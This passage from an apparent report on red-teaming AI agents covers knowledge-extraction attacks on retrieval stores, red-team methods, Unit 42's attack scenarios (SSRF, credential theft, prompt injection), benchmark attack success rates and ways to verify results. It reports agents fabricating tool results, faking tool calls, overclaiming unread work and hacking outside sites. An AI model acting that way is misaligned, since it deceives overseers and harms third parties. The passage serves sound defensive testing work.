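Access control at the data layer limits which records an extractor can reach. Zang and colleagues divided the records in each of three stores among three membership levels and had the tool's own software filter them by the user's level. ToolSiphon recovered no records above the attacker's level, but it recovered an average of 68.6% of those within it. Access control therefore protects well against broken isolation but does little to stop paying customers from copying the records their subscription covers.

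Many tools may lack even that boundary. Zang and colleagues examined the documentation of 4,626 tools that return information and found that 56.2% described no fine-grained access control. A tool may have controls that its documentation omits, but when they inspected the code of 735 official plugins for Dify, a platform for building agents, they found no such control in 76.2%. Both audits used language models for classification, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

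Query limits are easier to reason about. If an account can ask B questions, each answer reveals at most k records and the store holds N, then

share recovered ≤ B × k / N.

An attacker limited to 200 questions, with five records per answer, could in principle recover all of a 200-record store but no more than 1% of one with 100,000 records. The limit is therefore nearly useless for small collections, though it helps protect large ones. Even then, an attacker can spread the questions over several accounts, and the 1% may include the records they want.

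Filters that examine one question or answer at a time have not worked well. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, describe four common defences: blocking suspicious questions, setting a minimum relevance for retrieved passages, telling the model not to reveal private text, and having it summarise. They note that a strict relevance threshold also excludes passages that honest users need. In Zang and colleagues' tests, a keyword filter reduced recovery of the medical records only from 82% to 77%, while instructing the agent to refuse extraction reduced it to 58%. Each of ToolSiphon's questions looks like an ordinary request, so the intent shows only in the sequence.

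A deployer can monitor the sequence by logging which records the system retrieves for each account and counting the distinct ones. An attacker can't disguise that count by rewording the questions. This looks more promising than guessing at intent, but the evidence is thin, since only 2 of the 56 defence papers in the survey address cumulative attacks of this kind. The exam questions suggest that a threshold low enough to catch an extractor early would also flag some honest heavy users. The deployer could slow those accounts down or have someone review them before blocking anyone.

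Monitoring usually detects extraction after the attacker has taken some records. That may be acceptable for research reports, whose value lies in the whole collection, but not for a patient's name or a password. The deployer should remove such details before indexing, as *SoK* suggests, unless the system needs them to answer.

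## How a red-team exercise on an agent is run

A red team has much to decide before it starts testing an agent for tool-call abuse, SSRF or leaks between customers. Published methods divide the work differently. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) has three processes. The guide for agents from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has four phases, which *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)* summarises as preparation, execution, analysis and reporting.

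A newer manual from the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* initiative has eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, describes them. Most divide the same work more finely, but one adds a check on whether a compromise can outlast a single chat session, and the last adds a step that turns successful attacks into tests that developers can rerun.

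### From permission to retest

Suppose a company wants to test an agent that pays its bills. It first writes down which systems the red team may attack, which actions are off limits and who can stop the test. The company can give permission only for what it controls. If the agent pays through a bank's service, the team may attack the agent but not the bank, so the team needs a test account or a stand-in for the bank.

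The team then lists the agent's tools, the credentials each tool uses and the people who can write to the sources the agent reads. Here the list might include a payment tool, a supplier directory and an inbox that anyone with the address can email. The team should build the list from the running system as well as the documentation, since staff may have added a tool or widened a permission without recording it.

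The threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A test that simulates a supplier who can send one invoice and wants to be paid twice will differ from one that simulates an employee who can argue with the agent for hours. The team also decides how much its testers may see, which affects what they can find.

The team should return the agent to the same starting state before each attempt. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* points out that agents can vary their steps and keep state, so one attempt may otherwise affect the next. The team should also send ordinary invoices, because an agent that refuses every invoice would pass every security test.

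Testers don't need a successful injection to find out how much harm an attack could do. In one test from the Cloud Security Alliance's guide, they take the credentials of a deliberately compromised agent and check which connected systems those credentials can access. The Alliance also recommends testing whole workflows and the connections between agents, as well as the model on its own.

For each attempt, the team saves the hostile text, the agent's tool calls with their arguments, and the payment system's own record, which the team needs to decide whether the attack succeeded. The report then gives the cause, reach and fix of each weakness. If a planted invoice redirected a payment, the cause might be that nothing checked the new account number, and the reach would be the largest payment the agent can make without approval.

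After the fix, the team repeats the original attack and tries other ways to achieve the same effect, because a first fix may be incomplete, as LibreChat's was.

### What the testers can see

In black-box testing, the testers have only what an outside attacker would have, such as a chat window or an email address. This shows realistically what a stranger could achieve in the time available. But they may never discover one of the agent's valuable tools, and they can't easily tell a secure agent from one they attacked badly.

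Black-box testers can also misread what the agent did. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, frequently saw agents make a harmful tool call and then refuse the request. They suspect this happens because some frameworks, the ready-made code developers build agents on, send several tool calls at once, leaving the model little chance to consider each one. A tester who saw only the refusal would record a failed attack. A tester could also wrongly record a success when an agent claims to have done something it never attempted.

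Testers with logs and configuration can catch both mistakes. They can also see that a payment tool doesn't check the payee, which might take an outsider weeks to find. However, they may report weaknesses that no plausible attacker could reach. Configuration files describe how a system should behave, which may differ from how it actually behaves. Logs also have gaps. For example, a log of tool calls may show that the agent opened a public web address but not that the site redirected the request to an internal one.

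Full access can narrow a test if the team checks only the documented tools, because it would then miss flaws elsewhere, such as the one in Spring AI's login code.

A deployer testing its own agent has little reason to choose only one kind of access. Some testers can attack from outside while others watch the logs, and the whole team can then check the configuration for anything the attackers missed. If the team has time for only one, access to the logs seems more valuable, because a real attacker may have far longer than the red team to find the same weakness.

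### Unit 42's investment assistant

In May 2025 Unit 42 described an exercise on an investment assistant it had built in two open-source frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. Both versions had the same instructions, models and tools. One agent took the user's requests and passed work to a news agent and a stock agent. The news agent had a search engine and a web page reader. The stock agent had a database of users' portfolios, a source of share prices and a code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes. The users and their transactions were invented.

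Unit 42 ran nine scenarios on both versions, each in a new session.

| | Attacker's goal | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learn which agents there are | The first agent has to know its co-workers |
| 2 | Learn each agent's instructions | The first agent forwarded users' questions to the others |
| 3 | Learn the tool schemas | The same forwarding |
| 4 | Reach a private web server | The page reader could contact any address |
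| 5 | Read files containing credentials | The code interpreter shared a folder with its host machine |
| 6 | Obtain a cloud access token | The code interpreter could reach the metadata service |
| 7 | Read all users' transactions | A database tool was open to SQL injection |
| 8 | Read another user's transaction | A database tool did not check who owned the record |
| 9 | Obtain a user's conversation history | The assistant obeyed text on a web page and could contact outside sites |

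The first three scenarios are capability listing, which gives the attacker information to use later. For example, an agent's instructions or tool descriptions often give the location of the shared folder, so an attacker who has extracted them knows where to look for credentials. In the first eight scenarios, the attacker is a user of the assistant. In the ninth, the attacker is anyone who can plant text on a page the assistant may read, and Unit 42 assumed that this attacker already knew the page reader's name and schema.

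The exercise doesn't measure how much the capability listing helped. Unit 42 built the assistant, so it already knew the design, and it did not compare attackers with and without the listing. Some of the later attacks seem to have needed very little information from it. The request for the private server reached the news agent without any special instruction, and the request for another user's transaction looked like an ordinary customer's question.

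Unit 42 concluded that most of the weaknesses came from insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools, not from the frameworks. Running the same attacks on two frameworks reasonably supports this, although both versions used the same tools, so a flaw in a tool would appear in both. The page reader that could contact any address came from CrewAI's own tool collection, so a framework's maintainers may share responsibility for unsafe defaults even if the code that coordinates the agents is sound.

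Unit 42 recommends combining stricter instructions, filters on what enters and leaves the agent, input checks inside the tools, regular vulnerability scans of the tools, and tighter isolation of the code interpreter. For the eighth scenario it lists only the scans, because the request contains nothing suspicious for a filter to catch. The database tool has to check whether the person asking owns the record.

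These results show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would work, because Unit 42 gives no success rates. Its parent company sells security products for agents, and Unit 42 argues that general-purpose security is insufficient and that organisations must adopt specialised products such as its own. Others can check the demonstrations, since Unit 42 released the code and data. The case for buying specialised products is weaker, because ordinary engineering, such as keeping credentials out of a shared folder and blocking network access to the metadata service, would have stopped most of the serious scenarios.

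### Simulated services

A team working by hand can cover only a limited number of scenarios. Automation allows thousands, provided the attacks have somewhere safe to run.

Chen and colleagues built more than 50 simulated services in 14 domains, including stand-ins for Gmail, Slack and PayPal. The simulated tools copy the names, descriptions and parameters of real ones, and testers can reset each service to a chosen state. After an attack, a program checks whether the service changed as the attacker wanted, for instance whether a payment went through.

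An automated attacker revised each attack up to ten times against a stand-in agent, such as one running GPT-5.1. Chen and colleagues selected from the attacks that worked and ran the same ones on eight combinations of framework and model. A third party had planted hostile content in 1,998 tasks, and the user was the attacker in 1,878. Another 2,806 tasks were ordinary ones that tested whether the agents were useful.

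| Framework and model | Third-party attacks that succeeded | User attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
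| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |

Chen and colleagues call Claude Code the most robust agent under both kinds of attack, but in their figures OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 resisted third-party attacks better. GPT-OSS-120B, in the third row, completed barely a third of the ordinary tasks, so some attacks on it probably failed because it couldn't finish the attacker's task either.

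The success rates measure how often attacks that had worked against one agent also worked against another. They don't measure how often an agent would fail in normal use, and attacks tailored to each agent might succeed more often. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents the malicious goals without any optimised attack, almost all of the agents refused nearly every time, so a deployer who tested only such plain requests would get a reassuring result.

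Third-party attacks on agents running GPT-5.2 succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's framework and 35.6% in OpenClaw. Unit 42 found that the same weaknesses can appear in different frameworks, but the choice of framework still seems to affect how often attackers can exploit them.

This kind of testing is expensive to set up. The project took 17 specialists about 16,000 hours over 20 months, plus about $120,000 in model usage fees. Few deployers could afford to build such a platform, but Chen and colleagues have released theirs, and in principle any agent that supports MCP can connect to it.

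### Attackers that learn from each attempt

A human tester who finds a promising weakness will usually pursue it. Zhang, Lv and colleagues at Microsoft Research automated that decision in *CART* (2026). One model writes a test, the target responds, and a judge model scores the result. That score influences the choice of the next test.

After a first pass through every category of risk, the system mostly picks the next category by chance, with the odds favouring known weaknesses. For each category r it draws a random number

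θᵣ ~ Beta(fᵣ + 1, nᵣ − fᵣ + 1),

where nᵣ is the number of tests so far and fᵣ is the number that exposed a failure. It then tests the category with the highest draw. A category with six failures in ten tests has an average draw of 0.58, one with no failures in ten tests has 0.08, and an untested one has 0.5. The system therefore spends most of its effort where it has found failures, but keeps returning to areas it knows little about. In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 found nothing. The thirteenth exposed a failure, and the system went on to spend 58 of the 87 tests after the first pass on the two weakest categories.

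Zhang and colleagues compared an adaptive system with replaying fixed prompts from existing benchmarks. In the agent tests, which used seven models and mock tools, replay found almost no failures, while the adaptive system found a substantial number for every model. Most of these failures involved malicious tools registered with the agent.

The comparison measures how many failures each way of testing finds. The adaptive system deliberately returns to weak areas, which raises its failure rate, and Zhang and colleagues warn against reading that rate as an estimate of failures in real use. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from learning, because the adaptive system rewrote the benchmark prompts as well as choosing among them. A system that rewrote them at random might have done nearly as well, and Zhang and colleagues propose that comparison as future work.

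A separate experiment on text responses without tools kept the target model, Kimi K2.6, fixed and varied the attacking model and the judge. The target failed between 8.1% and 77.0% of its tests. The choice of attacking model accounted for about 74% of the variation and the choice of judge for about 6%, with the rest depending on the pairing. These shares are rough because each pairing had only one run, but a red team that reports a failure rate should name the model that wrote the attacks.

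### Tests written for a company's own tools

Most benchmarks come with their own tools, which may have little in common with those of a company's agent. *Agent vs. Agent* (Kulkarni, Wu and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) describes a system that reads the definitions of an agent's tools, writes harmful tasks that those tools could carry out, and writes a program to grade each task. A second model revises the request after each failed attempt. The attacker is always the agent's user, which suits a company that has vetted its tools and worries mainly about misuse by its customers or staff.

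Kulkarni and colleagues tried this on 174 tools modelled on apps such as Gmail, Venmo and Spotify and generated 71 tasks. The five models they tested refused between 94% and 98% of the initial requests. After two further revisions, GPT-4o's average harm score rose from 0.02 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 0.13. With six revisions, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.62.

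An agent can earn partial credit for completing part of a task, so an average score of 0.45 doesn't mean that 45% of attacks fully succeeded, even though the paper's abstract calls such scores success rates. The models are old now, so the method is of more lasting interest than the numbers. Most of the improvement on an existing benchmark came from the first two revisions, which suggests that a company with a small budget could find many of the weaknesses this method detects.

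Kulkarni and colleagues designed the system for companies' own workflows but did not test it on one. Their tools were short programs, and the one they publish as an example returns a success message if the agent supplies the required arguments. The experiment therefore measured whether a model would attempt a harmful task, not whether a company's payment system would have accepted the request.

### What PyRIT can't observe

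Many deployers will start with an existing tool. One of the best known is PyRIT, a free toolkit from Microsoft that can send large numbers of hostile prompts, adapt its conversation to the target's replies, and score and log those replies. In *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance rates it highly for these tasks but expects an expert to choose the strategy and interpret the results.

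PyRIT's main weakness in testing agents is that it observes only text. If an agent writes that it will disable a firewall, PyRIT can record the sentence but can't detect whether the agent called the firewall's controls. It also can't track an agent's internal state or test how several agents work together without custom additions.

Permissions are particularly hard to test because a model's replies don't show what permissions it has. In one of the Alliance's sample tests, the prompts tell the model that it has become an administrator, and PyRIT checks whether it refuses privileged requests. The model may play along without having those privileges, in which case nothing happens. It may also refuse while running with an administrator's credentials, which a different attack could exploit.

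The Cloud Security Alliance rates PyRIT's support at over 95% for core red-teaming tasks and 40% for checking the behaviour of a whole agent system. It doesn't show how it calculated these percentages, so their order is more informative than their exact values. In a companion article, *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), the Alliance advises deployers to record the agent's actual tool calls and compare them with what the model wrote. A team that uses PyRIT on an agent without these records is doing black-box testing, even if it has permission to see the logs.

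### What simulation loses

Chen and colleagues' main results include no test on a live service. They argue that the results should apply to real services because the simulated tools have the same interfaces, but much of what determines the damage lies outside the interface.

A real payment tool acts with a credential that somebody set up, perhaps years ago, and that may allow far more than the job requires. A simulation can miss these excess permissions because a simulated tool has only the permissions its designer gave it. For example, someone simulating Copilot Studio from its documentation would probably not have given the machine access to a database's master keys.

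Networks are just as hard to imitate. The mock tools in CART return fixed replies and make no network connections, so testers can't use them to find out whether a page reader can reach the metadata service. Unit 42 could test for this because its exercise had real network connections, although its users were invented.

Testing on invented data can give misleading results. An attacker's planted documents have to outrank genuine ones in retrieval, so a test on a store of invented documents may give the wrong attack success rate for the real store. Real inboxes also contain old threads and half-finished instructions that nobody would think to write for a simulation.

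Some of these omissions can make attacks succeed more often in simulation than they would in practice. A real bank might reject the payment, or a colleague might notice it and call the supplier. Other omissions can have the opposite effect, so without some live testing, a deployer can't tell whether a simulated success rate is too high or too low.

In a live test, however, the agent may send money that the company can't recover, show customers' records to the testers, or contact a system whose owner never agreed to the test. It may contact such a system without being asked, as the OpenAI agents did when they tried to break into outside websites. A red team should therefore limit where the agent can send requests during a live test, even if none of the text the team plants mentions an outside system.

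It seems sensible to start with simulation to find out which attacks tend to work on an agent, then repeat the most successful ones on a copy of the company's own system. The copy should have invented records but the same network rules and credentials with equivalent rights, because narrower credentials would hide the weaknesses that simulation misses. A few harmless checks on the live system can then confirm that the copy was accurate. For the bill-paying agent, the team could plant a one-cent invoice payable to an account the company owns and ask the bank whether the payment arrived.

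## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

A red team has to check with the bank whether a one-cent payment arrived, because the agent's own report is weak evidence. An agent may say it did something it never did, or refuse a request after already carrying it out. Several studies have measured how often this happens.

### Invented results and late refusals

Some invented results come from the software around the model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined wrong answers from 13 models. Depending on the model, the agent stated a tool's result although no tool had run in 0% to 42.5% of these answers. In 462 of the 469 wrong answers that proprietary models gave without a tool running, the model wrote the tool call and a final answer together, and the program running the agent accepted the answer and stopped before executing the call. The same model may therefore invent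 fewer results in other software.

Agents can also invent results when a tool fails. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) introduced tool faults into 2,100 runs with four agents. Between 6% and 26% of runs ended with the agent stating a wrong answer as fact, typically because it had accepted faulty data without retrying or mentioning a problem. Attacks often cause tool errors, for instance when a firewall blocks a request, so testers should expect some of the internal pages that agents display to be invented.

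Agents also overstate their work when nothing is broken. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 12 models to review collections of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those runs, its report either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. One agent opened only one of 240 mathematical proofs but reported that it had read them all in full.

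In the opposite error, the model's final message declines the request, but the record shows that it has already made the forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, observed this in all six models they tested with simulated tools. They found 219 cases even when the system prompt told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reproduced the pattern in models with downloadable weights, using plain harmful requests.

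*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared matched requests in separate runs, with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. This is further evidence that chat tests are a poor guide to how agents behave, though it doesn't show that the agents misreported anything.

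### Ranking the evidence

Evidence is stronger when neither the agent nor the attacker could have written it. In *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, Fujiyama and Shamim (2026) tried to fake the evidence that an automated security tester relied on. They fooled 9 of its 15 checks, and all 9 read text or structure that an attacker could supply. Their attempts failed against the other six, which relied on a secret chosen by the tester, a request arriving at a separate server, or a fresh reading of the stored data. Weak checks are also common elsewhere. In a public collection of 12,203 checks for security scanners, 95.8% read only what the scanned machine supplied.

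For an agent, the main kinds of evidence run from weakest to strongest roughly as follows.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's statement | The model produced these words | Whether any tool ran |
| A tool-call log | The model requested this tool with these arguments | Whether the call ran, and where its request ended up |
| The receiving server's record | A request arrived at a certain time from a certain machine | Whether the attacker saw the reply |
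| A changed state | The payment, message or file now exists | What caused it, and whether anyone had authorised it |
| A planted marker | Content came from the place where the tester put it | Whether more sensitive content would also come out |

A tool-call log is reliable evidence of whether an attack succeeded only if the agent can't write to it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The software that executes the calls should therefore keep the log where the agent can't access it.

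Testers can misjudge a run if they check only whether the state changed. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) describes a simulated shop in which a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to share identifying details. The agent made up a name and zip code, the shop's software accepted them, and the automatic check scored the run as a complete success. The check should also have tested whether the agent had verified the customer. Testers also need a record of the state before the attack, because a payment they find afterward might have come from an ordinary invoice.

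A marker is a harmless random string that the tester puts where the attacker shouldn't be able to read it. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a marker of 16 letters and digits in the system prompt of 363 models and told each model to protect it. They counted an attack as successful only if the exact string appeared in a reply, and 296 models leaked it. There are 62¹⁶, or about 5 × 10²⁸, possible strings, so a model that produces the right one has almost certainly copied it. An AI agent carried out the attacks, and the test software hid the string from the agent so that one conversation couldn't contaminate another.

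Exact matching misses a marker that the model encodes, paraphrases or reveals only in part. A model might also be less likely to reveal a customer's card number than a meaningless string. If the marker never appears, the tester knows only that those attempts failed. Testers should use a different marker in each location to tell which source leaked, and keep all of them out of their own messages, because the model can repeat a marker from a message.

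The order of the last two kinds of evidence in the table depends on the attack. A marker is the best evidence that information got out, but only the bank's records can show that money moved.

### A claimed tool list

Suppose a tester asks a support agent what it can do, and it lists eight tools, including one that issues refunds. A tool-call log won't show whether the list is accurate, because the model can read its tool schemas without calling anything. A tester without inside access might ask again in different ways and check whether the answers agree.

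In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used agreement of this kind to judge whether they had recovered the system prompts of 41 commercial models, and all 41 passed their threshold. But they acknowledge that where no prompt is public, their score "measures agreement across attempts rather than accuracy". Eleven of the models named the wrong developer when describing themselves, and six of those never gave the right one in repeated attempts, so consistent answers can evidently be wrong.

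Agreement still has some value, because it correlated closely with accuracy in tests with known prompts. The version of Grok's prompt that Zheng and colleagues recovered was also very similar in meaning to the one its developer had published. But 68% of the recovered prompts contained little beyond a basic identity and generic guidelines, which a model could probably have produced from its training alone.

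The deployer can settle this by comparing the eight tools with the schemas its software sent to the model in that session. If the testers mustn't see the schemas, the deployer can add a dummy tool with a random name to the test system. If that name appears in the agent's answer, the model has read it from its context. This doesn't confirm the other tools in the answer, so the deployer would still have to check that the refund tool exists.

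### A claimed request to an internal server

An agent can display what looks like a reply from the cloud's metadata service without having reached it, because the format of these replies is public and a model could write a convincing one from memory. A log showing that the model requested the internal address is better evidence, but the network may have blocked the request.

Testers often give the tool the address of a server they control and wait for a request to arrive. Fujiyama and Shamim's check for SSRF works this way, and they couldn't forge it. The request shows that the tool will contact an address chosen by someone else, but not that it can reach anything internal, because the attacker could already reach the tester's server. The tester also has to confirm which machine sent the request, since email filters and chat applications often open links automatically.

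To test whether an attack can reach internal servers, the deployer can put a harmless page containing a marker on an internal test server. If that server records a request from the tool's machine, the request got through. If the marker also appears in the agent's answer, the page's contents have reached whoever reads the answer. Otherwise, the attacker may have learned nothing. Most of these requests only read data, so there is usually no changed state to look for.

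Retrieving the marker page proves that the tool can reach one internal server, but not that it can reach the metadata service. The deployer can run a separate check for that from the tool's machine, using a cloud identity with no permissions so that nobody handles a working credential.

Fujiyama and Shamim warn that their stronger checks fail when the tested machine is malicious. Deployers have little reason to worry about this with their own servers, but a tool from an outside supplier could be built to send or suppress the expected request.

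### The ChatGPT report on Bugcrowd

Weak evidence was a problem in a case disclosed in 2026 on Bugcrowd, which handles security reports for companies. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes using ChatGPT for an ordinary purpose and receiving what appeared to be another user's medical information. He reported it to OpenAI's bounty programme as a failure to keep users' data separate.

According to the platform's records, a reviewer closed the first report as "Not reproducible", said there was too little information to replicate the finding and asked for proof of impact. Uzonyi filed a second report insisting that the data was real, which reviewers marked as a duplicate, and then filed a third. The first report was reopened after a broader internal review validated an underlying technical issue that "occurred only in narrow conditions". It received the top priority rating, P1, and a $2,000 reward,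 and OpenAI fixed the issue.

OpenAI acknowledged that Uzonyi had seen unexpected output that appeared to contain potentially sensitive information unrelated to his conversation. It did not confirm that the information was authentic, that it belonged to another user, or that it included personal or health data. Uzonyi's abstract describes the content as another user's data "later confirmed by the vendor to be authentic", but a note after the list of events states that OpenAI did not confirm this. The recorded events are evidence of a real flaw, but they do not establish whether a patient's record leaked.

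Uzonyi had only the lowest kind of evidence in the table, the model's output. Detailed medical text doesn't prove a leak, because models can invent names, dates and diagnoses. The reviewer's failure to reproduce the output didn't rule out a leak, since a fault that depends on rare conditions may not recur when someone repeats the prompt. OpenAI, unlike Uzonyi, could have searched its stored files for the text and checked what its systems had supplied to the model in that conversation.

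He proposes that companies check such reports against their own records before closing them, and treat specific, consistent personal details as a reason to look. This seems right, as long as the details only trigger the check and don't decide its result. A red team can avoid ambiguity about whether the model made something up by planting a marker in one test account and looking for it from another, as in the tests for leaks between customers.

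### How reliable judge models are

Red teams often use a judge model for questions that records can't answer, such as whether an agent's reply hid an attack from its user. Findings on how far to trust these judges seem at first to conflict.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) compared four safety judges with human ratings of whether a model's response was harmful. The responses came from four models under several kinds of attack. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance, and changing the threshold for a harmful verdict didn't fix this. Using several judges didn't either, because on some types of request they were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with the human raters.

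The sample was hard to classify because people rated only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. Plain refusals, which are usually easy to classify, were mostly missing. The result is therefore weak evidence of a judge's accuracy across all responses, but it matters a great deal for attack success rates, which count only flagged responses. Schwinn and colleagues suggest multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that people confirm. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after this correction.

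Smyth and colleagues' judge looks much more dependable, but it had an easier task. It classified 774 incomplete file reviews by whether the agent's report admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed a full review. The judge received a measured list of the files the agent had and hadn't opened, so it only had to compare the report with that list. Smyth and colleagues ran it eight times on each review, and all eight verdicts agreed in 705 cases (91.1%). These repeated runs measured the judge's consistency, not whether its verdicts were correct.

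| Study | What the judge decided | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwinn and colleagues | Whether a response was harmful | Human ratings | Slightly better than chance |
| Smyth and colleagues | Whether a report disclosed unread files | The same judge, eight times | 91.1% unanimous |
| *Beyond fabrication* | Whether AI-written papers passed a check on their numbers | A second judge | Same verdict on 22 of 30 |

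In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), one judge passed 12 papers and the other passed 6, but both ranked the three groups of AI agents in the same order. Comparisons between systems may therefore depend less on the choice of judge than pass rates do.

A judge can easily be made consistent without being accurate. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that a judge gave identical verdicts every time once they turned off the randomness in its output. With randomness on, requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered measured attack success by 12 to 24 percentage points. Repetition exposes verdicts that depend on chance, but it doesn't reveal when a judge consistently misclassifies a certain kind of reply.

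The tested model's writing style can also affect the verdict. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changes in style alone could add up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful responses a judge missed. Replacing the judge with a fixed rule may not help. In Fujiyama and Shamim's tests, a rule that searched the response for telltale text was easier to fool than the judge models, because an attacker had to control far less of the response.

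False alarms matter most when attacks rarely work. If a share s of attempts truly succeed, and the judge flags a share t of the successes and a share f of the failures, the reported success rate is

r = s × t + (1 − s) × f.

Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge flags 90% of the successes but also 5% of the failures. The reported success rate is then about 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate, and roughly 85% of the flagged attacks are false alarms. The team should check every flagged attempt against stronger evidence before calling it a finding. It should also have people read a random sample of the attempts the judge rejected, to look for successes the judge missed.

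Where a record exists, the evaluation should use it instead of the judge to determine what happened. For the bill-paying agent, the bank's records can show whether the money moved. The judge can then use those records and the agent's final message to decide whether the user would have noticed.

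## Reproducibility of findings

When a planted invoice gets an agent to transfer money, the bank's records can show that the attack worked once, but not whether it would work again or on next month's version of the agent. People who call a finding "reproducible" may mean any of four things.

| Question | What stays the same | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the attack work again? | The attack, the system and the task | Only chance |
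| Does another team get the same rate? | The attack and the system, as the original team described them | The testers, their software and their judge |
| Does the attack carry over? | The attack | The model or the task |
| Does it survive an update? | The attack and the task | The version of the model, its tools or its safeguards |

A finding may reproduce under some conditions but not others. For example, many attacks in the 2026 competition worked on one model but failed on another.

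### Flaws in code and tendencies in models

A flaw in ordinary code usually repeats exactly. If a page-fetching tool never checks addresses, it will fetch an internal page every time a caller asks for one, so one well-documented demonstration is enough. Exceptions include flaws that depend on timing or, as in the ChatGPT case on Bugcrowd, on rare conditions.

The same attack on an AI agent may succeed on some attempts and fail on others, even if nobody has changed the agent. For example, a planted invoice may cause the agent to redirect a payment on Monday but not on Tuesday. One success proves only that the success rate is above zero, so a tester has to repeat the attack and count the successes to estimate the rate.

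Many attacks on agents combine model behavior that varies between runs with a tool flaw that reproduces reliably. Suppose a planted web page gets the model to request an internal address in one run out of twenty, and the tool fetches that address every time the model requests it. If the team reports only a 5% success rate, the developer may think the tool is mostly safe. The team should call the tool directly, which normally confirms the flaw in one attempt, and separately measure how often the model makes the request.

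When a red team uses an AI agent as the attacker, results vary between runs against the same flaw. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) set an agent to reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. The agent succeeded on 56 in one run and 52 in an identical second run, but 11 of the successes occurred only in the first run and 7 only in the second. A third attempt at the remaining 37 flaws added one success, and later attempts added none. The second run was clearly worthwhile, but a better attacker might still exploit the 36 flaws that this agent never reproduced.

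### What varies between attempts

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token. One different token early in a run can lead to a different tool call, and then to a different result for the model to read.

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the output should in principle never change. Monteuuis and colleagues tested this by asking two commercial models 20 harmless questions ten times each. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's 58.5%. Many of the differences may have been trivial, but a tester can't assume that a temperature of zero makes an attack repeatable.

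Serving hardware is one likely reason the same prompt can produce different outputs. A provider's machines process many users' requests together and may round numbers slightly differently depending on which requests are grouped. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks. Testers can't control this on a hosted service.

Providers can also change the model behind a name, or the filters around it, without telling anyone, and deployers can reword a tool's description. A tester who gets a different rate a month later may therefore be testing a different system.

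The content an agent reads changes too. A website may publish a new page, or a new document may push a planted one out of the search results. Content can change even in a controlled test. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, recorded two apparently successful attacks on recent models using a simulated bank page, then excluded both because the correct balance had changed during the experiment.

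Stored memory can also change the result unless the team resets the agent before each attempt. For example, an agent that saved a note about a suspicious invoice may reject the next one.

Agents sometimes fail even without an attack. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) compared 9,449 pairs of web-agent runs, one clean and one attacked, on the same task with the same random seed (the number that starts the random choices). In 29.1% of pairs, the agent completed the task in the clean run and failed under attack. In 5.5%, the reverse happened, presumably by chance, so some of the 29.1% must be chance as well. A red team that measures harm to the user's task therefore needs control runs without an attack.

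### How much identical reruns differ

Several teams have rerun their own tests without deliberately changing anything. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) repeated 510 attacks on a system that chooses from a declared set of actions. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) repeated part of a benchmark for agents that carry out longer tasks. *Divide and Inject* (2026) repeated the whole automated search for an attack on four models.

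In two other studies, the agents handled money. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked groups of agents that decide together whether to buy or sell an asset. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) had a model play a scammer who talks to a user's personal agent over many turns.

| Study | Runs | Variation |
|---|---|---|
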